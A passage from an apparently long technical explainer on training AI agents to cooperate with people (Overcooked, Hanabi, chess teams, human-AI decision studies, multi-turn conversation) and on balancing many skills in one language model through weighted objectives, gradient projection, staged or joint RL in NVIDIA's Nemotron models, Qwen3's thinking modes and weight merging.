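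Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people play, each with one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored significantly higher than the others overall. It did better in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. This comparison excluded 41 games in which people seemed more interested in testing the agent than in cooking. With those games included, its advantage over plain self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

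The differences were smaller with people than with the stand-in, probably because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them. A team can therefore score respectably even when the person is doing all the adapting. Carroll and colleagues did not report a final score for the human-aware agent paired with a copy of itself, so nobody knows how much its flexibility lowered that score.

### Training with varied partners

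The human-aware agent may have done better because its training partner behaved like a person, or just because that partner was less predictable than a copy of the agent. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely but couldn't rule it out. Strouse, McKee and colleagues made it look much more plausible in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), where they trained a good partner without recordings of people.

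Their method is called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from different random starting weights, so that they could arrive at different conventions. They saved an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each agent. A new agent then learned to cook with all 96 versions. These partners were no longer learning, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

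The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game with partners the agent had not encountered in training. Each column shows which partners it had trained with.

| Test partner | Fully trained only | Fully trained, with varied networks | All three stages of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model imitating people | 4.7 | 7.0 | 10.6 |
| Other self-play agents | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Untrained agents | 1.0 | 3.2 | 8.6 |

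Training with poor cooks mattered most. An agent that had trained only with experts delivered one soup per game with an untrained partner, presumably because it kept waiting for the partner to help. Varying the size and memory of the training partners' networks helped, but much less than including earlier, less skilled versions of those partners. Adding more training partners helped only up to a point. When paired with the model that imitated people, agents made 8.4 deliveries after training with 4 partners, 10.6 with 32, and 10.8 with 128.

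In a study with 114 people, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with any other agent, including one trained with an imitation of people. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, though only narrowly over the one trained with an imitation of people (p = 0.047). The Fictitious Co-Play agent used both pots about equally, as people do. One participant said that some other partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

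Human data may still be useful. The human-trained agent's practice partner had learned from only half the data in five recorded games per kitchen, and more recordings might have closed the gap. Fictitious Co-Play also requires the developer to train 32 extra agents, each for a billion steps. Strouse and colleagues, too, gave no score for their agent with a copy of itself, so the loss in self-play performance is unknown.

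Self-play partners can differ in skill and habits, but they are all trained towards the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen in which onion soup is the most efficient dish, so every self-play partner learns to make it. A person who dislikes onions may make tomato soup instead, and an agent trained with those partners disrupts that plan. The paper proposes adding training partners with different preferences, even when those preferences are inefficient.

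Other researchers have tried to create this variety deliberately. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, which trains an agent on conventions chosen to differ from one another. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher on average with this agent than with an expert human partner (3.25). The difference was only just significant (p = 0.045) and applies to one kitchen.

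Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained on many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied kitchens with varied partners in training. On the five original kitchens, its agents outscored those from earlier methods when paired with separately trained agents and with models that imitate people.

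### Other-Play and the card game Hanabi

A developer can also remove arbitrary conventions without training many partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same one, they both win its value. Nine identical levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

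An agent trained with its own copy learns to choose one of the 1-point levers, and the pair always wins 1 point. But an agent from another training run will probably have learned to choose a different lever. If each has picked one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Although the 0.9 lever scores slightly less with a copy, it works much better with an agent from another run because it's the only lever that both can identify.

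Self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest joint score, J. Other-Play changes the objective:

$$\text{self-play: } \max_\pi J(\pi^1, \pi^2) \qquad \text{Other-Play: } \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

Here φ is a random relabelling of things that are interchangeable under the rules, such as the nine identical levers. The agent still trains with itself, but its partner sees the labels shuffled in each game, so a convention that depends on a particular label stops working.

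The researchers tested this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints about colours or numbers and try to play each colour's cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Self-play agents can easily invent private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play the first card from the left. Other-Play shuffles the colours, so the code fails because a hint of "blue" reaches the partner as "blue" only a fifth of the time.

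Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to two versions of a leading self-play method. One version also had to predict which of its own cards it could safely play or discard. The table shows average scores.

| Training method | With its training partner | With a separately trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
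| Card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

An agent that scores 24 with its training partner may thus score 2.5 with another agent trained by the same method. Other-Play removed much of this gap and lowered the score with the original partner by at most 0.04 points. In the lever game, it lowered that score by 10%. The loss was probably smaller in Hanabi because that game has many good strategies that don't depend on arbitrary codes, whereas the choice between 1-point levers is always arbitrary.

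Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. With Other-Play, they averaged 15.75 points and ran out of lives in 45% of games. With self-play, they averaged 9.15 points and ran out of lives in 85%. Across 20 pairs of games with the same deck of cards, the Other-Play game had the higher score in 15 and tied in two.

Both agents did much worse with people than in these AI pairings. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with separately trained agents that differed only in their random starting point, so cooperation between AI systems from similar training runs is a poor guide to cooperation with people. Other-Play also requires developers to specify which labels are interchangeable, and it doesn't remove other conventions. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) found that agents trained this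 way tended to hint a card's number to mean "play it". Shuffling the colours doesn't affect that signal, so a human partner still has to learn it.

### Chess engines with weaker teammates

In Overcooked and Hanabi, the trouble comes mostly from habits. A large difference in skill can also cause trouble, even when the stronger player's moves are close to perfect. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studied this in chess. The strong player was Leela, a superhuman open-source engine. The weak player was a version of Maia, which imitates human players. This version was trained on games by players stronger than only about 20% of those on a popular chess site.

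The researchers used two kinds of team game. In the tag-team version, a coin flip before each move decides which teammate plays it, and the two can't consult. In "hand and brain", the stronger engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia decides which knight to move and where.

Leela chooses moves on the assumption that it will also play the next ones. Hamade and colleagues built three engines that take Maia into account:

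- The Maia-based engine looks ahead using only Maia's judgement of moves and positions.
- The averaging engine simulates the next two turns, allowing for each player who might make them, and chooses the move with the best average chance of winning.
- The retrained engine is a version of Leela tuned on games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia.

Each engine played with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia. The table gives the percentage of points won, with draws counting half, so 50 means the engine was as good a teammate as Leela.

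| Engine | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-based | 56.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
| Averaging | 66.5 | 56.5 | 14.0 |
| Retrained | 55.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 (tag-team version), 4.5 (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia itself | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0.0 |

All three purpose-built engines were better teammates than Leela, although Leela beat them easily in ordinary chess. Weakness alone didn't make an engine a good teammate, since Maia did very badly in the stronger engine's role. The averaging engine's moves lost slightly more winning chance than Leela's (1.37 percentage points per move compared with 1.16), but its Maia teammate lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's.

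Part of that difference came from setting traps for the opposing Maia. A version of the averaging engine that only set traps won 62.5% of the points, while one that only tried to help its teammate won 57%. Helping worked, but much of the advantage behind the 66.5% score would disappear in a task without an opponent.

The loss of solo strength was large and partly a matter of choice. When the researchers retrained Leela without teaching it any of Maia's moves, the new version was more than twice as successful in solo play against Leela, at 36.5%, but won only 52% as a teammate.

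Compatibility also depended on the partner's style. When the researchers replaced Maia with a different engine, weakened to about the same level, the averaging and retrained engines built for Maia won only 44%. The averaging engine did better with 23 models of individual human players, whose moves it predicted using a general Maia model. Its median score was 53.3%, and it clearly beat Leela's team in 18 of the 23 cases. No people took part, so these experiments can't show whether a real amateur would find the engines easier to play with.

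### Accuracy where the person relies on the machine

When a machine advises and a person decides, the machine's errors matter only if the person accepts them. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) analyses a simple case in which the machine recommends an answer and gives its confidence, and the person either accepts the answer or solves the problem alone.

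Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time. Machine A is right 90% of the time on every kind of case. Machine B is right only 85% of the time overall, but it marks 70% of cases as confident and is right on 98% of those. On the remaining cases it is right about 55% of the time. The person should accept everything from A, since 90% is better than 80%. With B, the person should accept the confident answers and handle the rest:

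$$0.7 \times 0.98 + 0.3 \times 0.80 = 0.926$$

The team scores 90% with Machine A, the more accurate machine, and 92.6% with the less accurate one. Machine A is better than the person everywhere, and nothing indicates which of its answers to check, so the person can't improve the team's score.

This result holds only if the person is still 80% accurate on the cases where B is unsure. Those cases may well be hard for people too, and if the person's accuracy on them falls below about 71%, A is the better teammate. The person also has to follow B's confidence marks. Someone who ignores them and accepts everything from B gets 85%, and someone who redoes half of the confident cases gets about 86%.

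Checking takes effort as well. Bansal and colleagues give a correct decision a value of 1, a wrong one a cost of β, and solving the case personally an extra cost of λ. If the person's own accuracy is a, accepting is worthwhile when the machine's confidence is at least

$$c = a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

With a = 0.8, β = 1 and λ = 0.1, the person should accept any answer with at least 75% confidence. The team then gets an average value per case of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80 with machine A and 0.926 − 0.074 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.822 with machine B. If the effort cost λ rises above about 0.17, the team does better with A.

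Bansal and colleagues tried to train machines to be better partners by rewarding the team's expected value. They used two types of model and four real datasets, on credit, reoffending and hospital deaths. They assumed that the person is always right but needs effort to solve each case. The expected value rose in six of the eight comparisons, but the team's actual value, calculated from right and wrong decisions, fell in all eight.

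The two measures can disagree because expected value depends on how confident the machine is. If it raises its confidence in a correct answer from 80% to 95%, the expected value rises, even though the person would have accepted the answer anyway. Solo accuracy fell by between 0.1 and nearly 25 percentage points. The argument that the most accurate machine may be the wrong choice is sound, but this training method did not produce a better teammate on the real data.

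### Do people and AI systems do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 studies of people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combinations did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. They fell short by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of the spread of the results (effect size −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

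This is a demanding comparison. Suppose the person working with Machine A replaces its answers with their own in a random fifth of cases. The team then scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88%, which is eight points better than the person alone but counts as a loss because A alone scores 90%. A hospital that must have a doctor make the final decision might reasonably care more about the eight-point gain.

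Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI helped when people were better than the AI alone, and hurt when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to accept advice. When the AI is clearly stronger, a person has fewer useful corrections to make and more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one. As AI systems improve, combining them with people will hurt performance on more tasks unless the systems also become better at showing when they need help.

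The studies in that review mostly tested systems much weaker than current ones. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses AI agents to update this kind of review, finding and screening studies and extracting their results with little human involvement. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, it found that human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two by 0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. This interval overlaps too much with the earlier review's to conclude that combinations have become worse, but newer studies evidently haven't reversed the finding.

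### When a request takes several messages

People often leave details out of their first request to a language model and add them as they see what it produces. Standard tests, however, tend to give the model a complete request in a single message.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task in simulated conversations, giving each request either all at once or over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average in the multi-message conversations, and all of the leading models they tested did significantly worse.

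When the details of a request arrived gradually, the models' best work suffered only somewhat, but their results became far less reliable. To take invented numbers, a model that scores between 80 and 90 on repeated attempts at a complete request might score between 30 and 85 when it gets the same details gradually. Laban and Hayashi found that when a model took a wrong turn in a conversation, it did not recover.

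Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts customers, then adds that the order should be by latest purchase, and later that closed accounts should be left out. A model that writes a complete program after the first message must fill in the missing requirements with guesses. Those guesses stay in the conversation, and the model may keep patching a design that no longer fits. Training that rewards a finished answer to every first message would encourage such early guesses.

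In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models can do the tasks but misread what the user intends, and that this, rather than unreliability, is the root cause. They report that a method aimed at these misreadings greatly reduced the losses in several models. Both explanations can fit the fact that a model often succeeds when the same information arrives in one message. If Liu and colleagues are right, a model that is better at programming could still get lost, and developers should work on how it interprets unfinished requests.

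This disagreement is hard to settle with scores alone. Misreading the user's intention early in the conversation could itself make the results unreliable, because some attempts would happen to start with the right guess. It would help to correct only the model's reading of the request and see how much of the loss remains.

### Rewarding a reply for where the conversation leads

*CollabLLM* (2025) changes the training reward instead. An ordinary reward scores each reply in isolation, which favours replies that look finished. CollabLLM scores each reply by its effect on the rest of the conversation, using a simulated user to write the user's later messages.

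Suppose a user asks for a job application letter without naming the job. The model can write a general letter, which scores 0.6 when judged alone, or ask which job it is for, which scores 0.2. The developer then simulates several continuations of each conversation and scores the final letters. If they average 0.5 after the general letter and 0.8 after the question, the new reward favours asking. A penalty for the user's time, say 0.1 for each extra exchange, would reduce the score for asking to 0.7, which is still higher than 0.5. If the user had named the job at the start, asking would add nothing and the penalty would make it the worse choice.

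In CollabLLM's user study, people rated a writing assistant from 1 to 10 after every three exchanges. The instructions described useful follow-up questions as a sign of a good assistant and the need for repeated clarification as a sign of a poor one. The distinction is sensible because counting questions would reward an assistant that delays the work.

The simulated user is the weak point, because a model that trains with only one could learn that user's habits, much as the Overcooked agents learned the habits of their copies. A simulated user might always answer questions patiently and accurately, while a real user may ignore them, change the subject or not know the answer. The results with varied cooking partners suggest that developers should also vary the simulated users, including some who are confused or impatient, though what worked in a small game may not work in conversation.

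Researchers have also proposed rewarding a model for abstaining when it doesn't yet know enough to answer. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), a study of how a conversation's history affects later replies, cites one such method, which also rewards correct answers. A model could learn to abstain too often, as with the "I don't know" rewards for unanswerable mathematics problems.

Either kind of training could make a model worse at requests that are complete in a single message, by teaching it to ask questions or wait when it already has everything it needs. To measure this effect, a developer would have to count unnecessary questions as well as wrong answers.

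## Training one model on many skills together

A developer who wants one model to solve problems, follow instructions and converse well usually has a different reward for each skill, and has to combine them into one training objective. The standard choice is a weighted sum:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, J_i(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network, and J with the subscript i is the model's average reward on skill i. The developer chooses each w, which sets how much that skill counts. The developer can multiply the skill's contribution to each update by w, or draw more training prompts for that skill.

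Suppose the best achievable scores in mathematics, x, and conversation, y, lie on the curve x² + y² = 1. This curve is the Pareto front, the set of results at which no model could improve one score without lowering the other. If both skills have the same weight w, the weighted sum of the scores is largest when both scores are 0.71. If mathematics has a weight of 0.8 and conversation 0.2, the sum is largest when the scores are 0.97 and 0.24. As long as every weight is positive, the result with the largest sum lies on the front, because any result off the front could be improved in one skill without lowering the other, which would increase the sum.

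However, there may be points on a front that no choice of w selects. Suppose a developer could produce only three models, which score 90 and 20, 20 and 90, and 50 and 50 on the two skills. None of them beats another on both skills, so all three are on the front. With equal weights, each specialist has a weighted sum of 55 and the balanced model has 50. Shifting the weights towards one skill raises the sum of the specialist in that skill, while the balanced model stays at 50, so a weighted sum never selects the balanced model. Multiplying the two scores would select it, since 50 × 50 is 2,500 and 90 × 20 is 1,800.

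Nobody knows the shape of the front for a real language model. Most training probably stops well short of it, in which case all the skills can still improve together. Even so, training on one skill can make another worse long before the model reaches that limit.

### When two skills pull in different directions

The gradient for a skill is the direction in which a small change to the network raises that skill's reward fastest, and its length is the rate of increase. Suppose a network has only two adjustable numbers, and the gradient is (3, 0) for mathematics and (−0.6, 0.8) for conversation. Multiplying the matching components and adding the results gives −1.8. The negative result means that the gradients are more than 90 degrees apart (about 127 degrees here), so a small step along either one lowers the other skill's reward. For example, moving the network by 0.01 times the mathematics gradient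 raises the mathematics reward by 0.09 and lowers the conversation reward by 0.018.

Training on both skills adds the gradients, giving (2.4, 0.8). A step of the same size then raises mathematics by 0.072 but still lowers conversation by 0.008. The model gets worse at conversation even while training on that skill, because the gradient for mathematics is three times as long.

Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed removing the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them. If two gradients form an obtuse angle, their method replaces the first with

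$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2$$

and does the same for the second. If they don't conflict, it leaves both alone. In the example, the mathematics gradient becomes (1.92, 1.44), which is at right angles to the original conversation gradient, and the conversation gradient becomes (0, 0.8). Their sum is (1.92, 2.24). A step of 0.01 times this sum raises mathematics by 0.058 and conversation by 0.006, so some of the progress in mathematics has paid for the repair.

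With two skills, a small enough adjusted step never hurts either one. With three or more, removing the conflict with one skill can bring back a conflict with another, so the result depends on the order in which the method compares them, which Yu and colleagues choose at random. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) argues that the effect of this random order casts doubt on whether the conflicting part is always the right part to remove. It also notes that the method has no clear objective at each step, and that Yu and colleagues proved convergence only for two tasks with convex losses, a mathematically simple case that excludes neural networks. Even in that case, the proof guarantees only that training reaches a point from which no small step would improve both skills, and at such a point the model can be much better at one skill than the other.

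Models learned substantially faster in the original experiments, and several variants followed. *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning* (2024) describes one that randomly drops one of two conflicting gradients, and another that also adjusts gradients that already agree. But in 2022 Kurin and colleagues found that simply adding up the losses, with ordinary regularisation, worked as well as methods of this kind or better, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Projection also requires a separate gradient for every skill, which takes a lot of computation for a large model with 20 or more skills. The developers of the language models described below rely mainly on choosing which training data to use, in what proportions and in what order.

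### The alignment tax

One of the first conflicts of this kind in a large language model appeared when OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company tuned GPT-3 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. People liked the tuned models' answers, but the models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Researchers call it an alignment tax when training a model to behave better weakens some of its other abilities.

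OpenAI's remedy was to mix ordinary pretraining text into the RL. Each update then followed the sum of two objectives, one for the preference reward and one for predicting the next token of the pretraining text:

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{preference}}(\theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The second term is the average log-probability that the model gives to pretraining text, and γ sets how much it counts. This is replay as a weighted sum. It greatly reduced the losses without making people like the answers less, though some losses remained. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-weight GPT-3.

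More recent results suggest that preference training no longer has to weaken a model's reasoning. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained NVIDIA models on one domain after another, starting with RLHF. The RLHF prompts included no mathematics or competitive programming, yet scores on both rose. An eight-billion-weight model improved by 10.5 points on a programming benchmark, more than it later gained from RL on programming itself. The researchers attribute this to RLHF making the model less repetitive and long-winded, so it could finish more solutions within its token limit.

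But the same stage lowered the model's score on IFEval, the test of simple instructions, from 70.8 to 50.1, so the loss had moved to a different skill. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because some of the RLHF prompts resembled those in the test, and because the reward model favoured qualities that people like even when those qualities conflicted with a strict rule. The researchers also found that including mathematics problems in RLHF lowered the score on a mathematics contest by about 2%, presumably because a model that predicts preferences can't reliably tell whether a solution is correct.

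### One domain after another

The table shows the eight-billion-weight model's scores after each training stage, in chronological order. ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to difficult requests. IFBench tests how well a model follows less familiar instructions than those in IFEval, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether it can repair real software.

| Benchmark | SFT | RLHF | Instructions | Mathematics | Programming | Software repair |
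|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| IFEval | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| IFBench | 21.2 | 24.5 | 40.5 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 40.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 37.2 |

Each skill improved greatly in its own stage and declined little in later ones. The AIME score, for instance, rose 6.7 points during RL on mathematics and later fell by 1.8. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the small changes to chance and to the choice of which saved version of the model to test. They think the model forgot little because RL trains it on its own answers, which Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments suggest limits forgetting, and because rewards for different domains often favour the same qualities.

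Training moves from general skills to specialised ones. RLHF comes first because it shortens the model's reasoning, which makes later RL on mathematics quicker and more successful. Mathematics comes before programming because the researchers had found that training on mathematics improves reasoning in both. When they tried training on instructions before RLHF, the results were much worse.

Training on instructions also created a conflict, because the automatic check ignores writing quality. For models that always reason before answering, the researchers therefore combined the check with the preference score. An answer that breaks an instruction scores 0, while one that follows it scores 1 plus a quality score between 0 and 1. Simply adding the two scores would still reward a well-written answer that broke the instruction.

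A few months later, NVIDIA reversed the first two stages. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) trains on instructions first, then on a mixture of science questions, tool use and structured output, and only later applies RLHF. RLHF now had a negligible effect on instruction-following, while training on instructions could still make answers less appealing to people, so it made sense to train on instructions first and use RLHF to repair the damage. One likely reason for the change is that the second version's judge reasons about answers before scoring them, whereas the first version's only produced a score. Wang and colleagues had expected a reasoning judge to handle strict instructions better. The training data and tasks also changed, so the judge may not be the only cause.

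The newer report concludes that no order of training stages is best for every model. Scores also fluctuated enough across the stages that NVIDIA added a round of distillation from specialist models partway through to recover lost performance.

The eight-billion-weight model from the first project also had a weakness in tool use, which was part of its SFT but had no RL stage. It beat Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, on every benchmark in the main comparison except one for tool use, where it scored 64.4 to Qwen3-8B's 68.1.

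### All domains at once

The alternative is to include every domain in every update. NVIDIA trains its main Nemotron 3 models this way, which *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) presents as a change from the separate stages used for earlier models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports steady gains on all benchmarks from training on all the RL environments together. An environment is a set of tasks with a way of scoring them, such as programming problems with hidden tests, or a simulated bank whose customers need help with a blocked card. Training on one environment at a time often caused losses elsewhere that the model never recovered.

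*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports similar results for 21 environments. Every update reflects all the tasks, so the conversation examples in a batch counteract changes that would damage conversation. In the gradient example, this reduced the harm to conversation from 0.018 to 0.008 per step, and a larger weight on conversation would have removed it.

NVIDIA still trained Super on software engineering in a separate stage, because these tasks take much longer. In a mixed batch, hundreds of finished mathematics answers might have to wait while the model was still editing and testing a program. RLHF came last, although the joint stage had also used the preference reward.

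One NVIDIA team found single-domain training very harmful, while another, the Cascade team, built its method on it. The Cascade team used safeguards that a single long run on one environment lacks. It began with a general stage, kept the prompts of different domains apart and changed the order of the domains when it caused trouble. The two teams' published scores don't settle which approach is better, because the models also differ in size, data and number of tasks.

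The second Cascade project uses both approaches. Its mixed stage is about 55% multiple-choice science questions, 30% tool use and 15% structured output. NVIDIA grouped these because training on them together didn't lower any benchmark scores, and because their answers take about the same time to write and check. RL on very long documents worked better alone, since scores on unrelated benchmarks fell when the team added other domains to that stage.

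*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that adding environments to joint training weakens each domain's signal and makes balancing harder. Super answered 256 prompts per update, so each of its 21 environments would supply about 12 if they had equal shares. To address this, NVIDIA also trained more than ten specialists, and the jointly trained model then learned from them. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), joint training is also the foundation for developing the specialists. That joint stage sends each answer to an automatic checker or a preference model, depending on the task.

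Some developers still train models in separate stages. In the same month, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) described a smaller model that went through RLHF and then several stages of RL on tasks with many steps. One stage, which used simulated external tools, raised the model's score on a tool-use benchmark from 48 to 56.

### Qwen3 and its two modes

Alibaba faced a similar trade-off with its Qwen3 models, released in spring 2025. They could either reason at length before answering (thinking mode) or answer immediately (non-thinking mode). *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that combining the modes would spare users the cost and trouble of running two models.

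Alibaba first trained the model to reason, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. A marker in the user's message indicated which mode to use, and in examples without reasoning, the space for it was empty. If a user cut the model's reasoning short, it could still answer from what it had worked out so far, although no example had taught it to do this directly. Only the largest models went through this process. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the smaller ones learned both modes by imitating the larger ones.

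In July 2025, Alibaba replaced the largest model with separate thinking and non-thinking versions. The table compares the original in thinking mode with the new thinking version, using scores collected by Wang and colleagues.

| Programming benchmark | Original, thinking mode | Separate thinking model |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 70.7 | 81.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 67.3 | 78.7 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, second quarter of 2025, easy | 52.3 | 77.6 |
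| LiveCodeBench Pro, second quarter of 2025, medium | 3.1 | 17.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1516 | 1979 |

These differences are large, but it's unclear how much of them came from combining the modes. The separate model came out months later, and Alibaba may have improved its data or trained it for longer. A fair test would give two models the same reasoning data and add non-thinking examples for only one of them.

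Wang and colleagues came close to this with their eight-billion-weight models. Both models learned from the same reasoning examples during SFT, and one, the combined model, also learned from examples without reasoning. Some of the later RL also differed, because the combined model had RLHF in both modes but was trained on strict instructions only in non-thinking mode. The combined model finished slightly behind the thinking-only model on AIME 2025, with 80.1 compared with 81.4, and on LiveCodeBench v6, with 71.1 compared with 71.4. It did better on IFEval, with 90.2 compared with 83.7, although it took that test in non-thinking mode, which suits such simple requests. A small model can evidently learn both modes with little loss in reasoning ability.

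Two choices seem to have helped. For general requests, the researchers gave the model two answers to the same prompt, one with reasoning and one without. During RLHF, they also split every batch equally between the two modes, which produced better reasoning scores than RLHF in thinking mode alone. But in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, although RLHF in both modes again brought slight gains on some benchmarks, it damaged instruction-following so badly that NVIDIA used only thinking mode.

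With Qwen3.5, Alibaba seems to have returned to combining thinking and non-thinking modes in one model. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests several Qwen3.5 models in both modes. Thinking raised the 27-billion-weight model's accuracy from 53.4% to 67.0% but lowered the four-billion-weight model's from 58.6% to 54.0%. If the return was deliberate, Alibaba presumably no longer considered the drawbacks of combining the modes too great.

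### How much each skill counts

Developers usually set the weights in the objective indirectly, through the amount of data they include for each skill. For the SFT of Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA estimated how much data each skill needed to reach its best score when trained alone, and used roughly that amount. The model went through small datasets many times and large ones only a few times. This is a practical starting point, but it ignores how data for one skill can help or harm another.

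In the RL stage, each batch contained a fixed share of prompts from each domain. NVIDIA first removed the prompts that the model always answered correctly. Training then moved gradually from easy prompts to hard ones within each domain. When NVIDIA kept the same shares but drew prompts at random, the model learned mostly from the easier tasks and made less progress on the hard ones.

Two domains with equal numbers of prompts can therefore have very different effects on the model. One reason lies in how these methods turn rewards into updates. The model answers each prompt several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward, r, with the others for the same prompt:

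$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Answers with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If a prompt's answers are all right or all wrong, there is no difference to learn from, and the prompt contributes nothing. Suppose a batch has 64 mathematics prompts that the model solves half the time and 64 programming prompts that it solves 1% of the time, with 16 attempts at each. Nearly all the mathematics prompts will have both right and wrong answers, but about 85% of the programming prompts will have only wrong ones. That leaves about ten programming prompts contributing to training, compared with nearly all 64 in mathematics.

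To limit this waste, Wang and colleagues removed mathematics problems that the model had solved on every attempt or on none in the previous pass through the data. They put back 10% of the unsolved problems, in case the model had since learned to solve them, and 1% of the solved ones, in case it had forgotten how. About 90% of the examples then contributed to training.

Longer answers can also give a domain more weight, because many developers average the updates over all the tokens in a batch. If 64 mathematics prompts have answers of 16,000 tokens and 64 conversation prompts have answers of 1,000, mathematics supplies 94% of the tokens. Averaging within each answer first would give the two domains equal weight. Wang and colleagues recommend this when RLHF becomes unstable, partly because it discourages answers from growing longer. A domain's influence on the model can still differ from its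 share of the tokens, because the updates from different tokens can reinforce one another or cancel out.

A small share of prompts can also have a wide effect. NVIDIA gave Nemotron 3 Super a low-effort mode, in which it reasons only briefly, by rewarding both correctness and brevity on 2% of the RL prompts, and later on 1%. These prompts covered only mathematics, science and, at first, programming, but the low-effort mode improved on a wide range of benchmarks.

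## Training specialists and combining them in one model

A developer can also use RL to train several copies of one model, each on a single domain such as mathematics or programming, and then combine these specialists into one model of the original size. According to *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), each team can choose its own rewards and settings, all the specialists can train at the same time, and a failed run forces only one domain to start again. Running the combined model for users is also cheaper than running several large specialists.

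### Merging the weights

Developers can combine specialists with the least computation by doing arithmetic on their weights, such as averaging them. This works only if the specialists started from the same saved model, or checkpoint. Two networks trained from different random weights can do the same job with their weights arranged differently, so averaging them usually produces a useless network.

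The table shows three ways to merge a mathematics specialist and a conversation specialist, in a toy model with three weights.

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics specialist | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Conversation specialist | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Averaging | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| TIES | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

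Averaging dilutes what each specialist learned. Only the mathematics specialist changed the first weight, by 0.8, so averaging the two specialists halves that change to 0.4, and averaging six would reduce it to a sixth of its original size.

Task arithmetic works with the changes themselves. It subtracts the checkpoint θ₀ from each specialist φ, adds up the differences, and adds the total back to the checkpoint with a coefficient λ:

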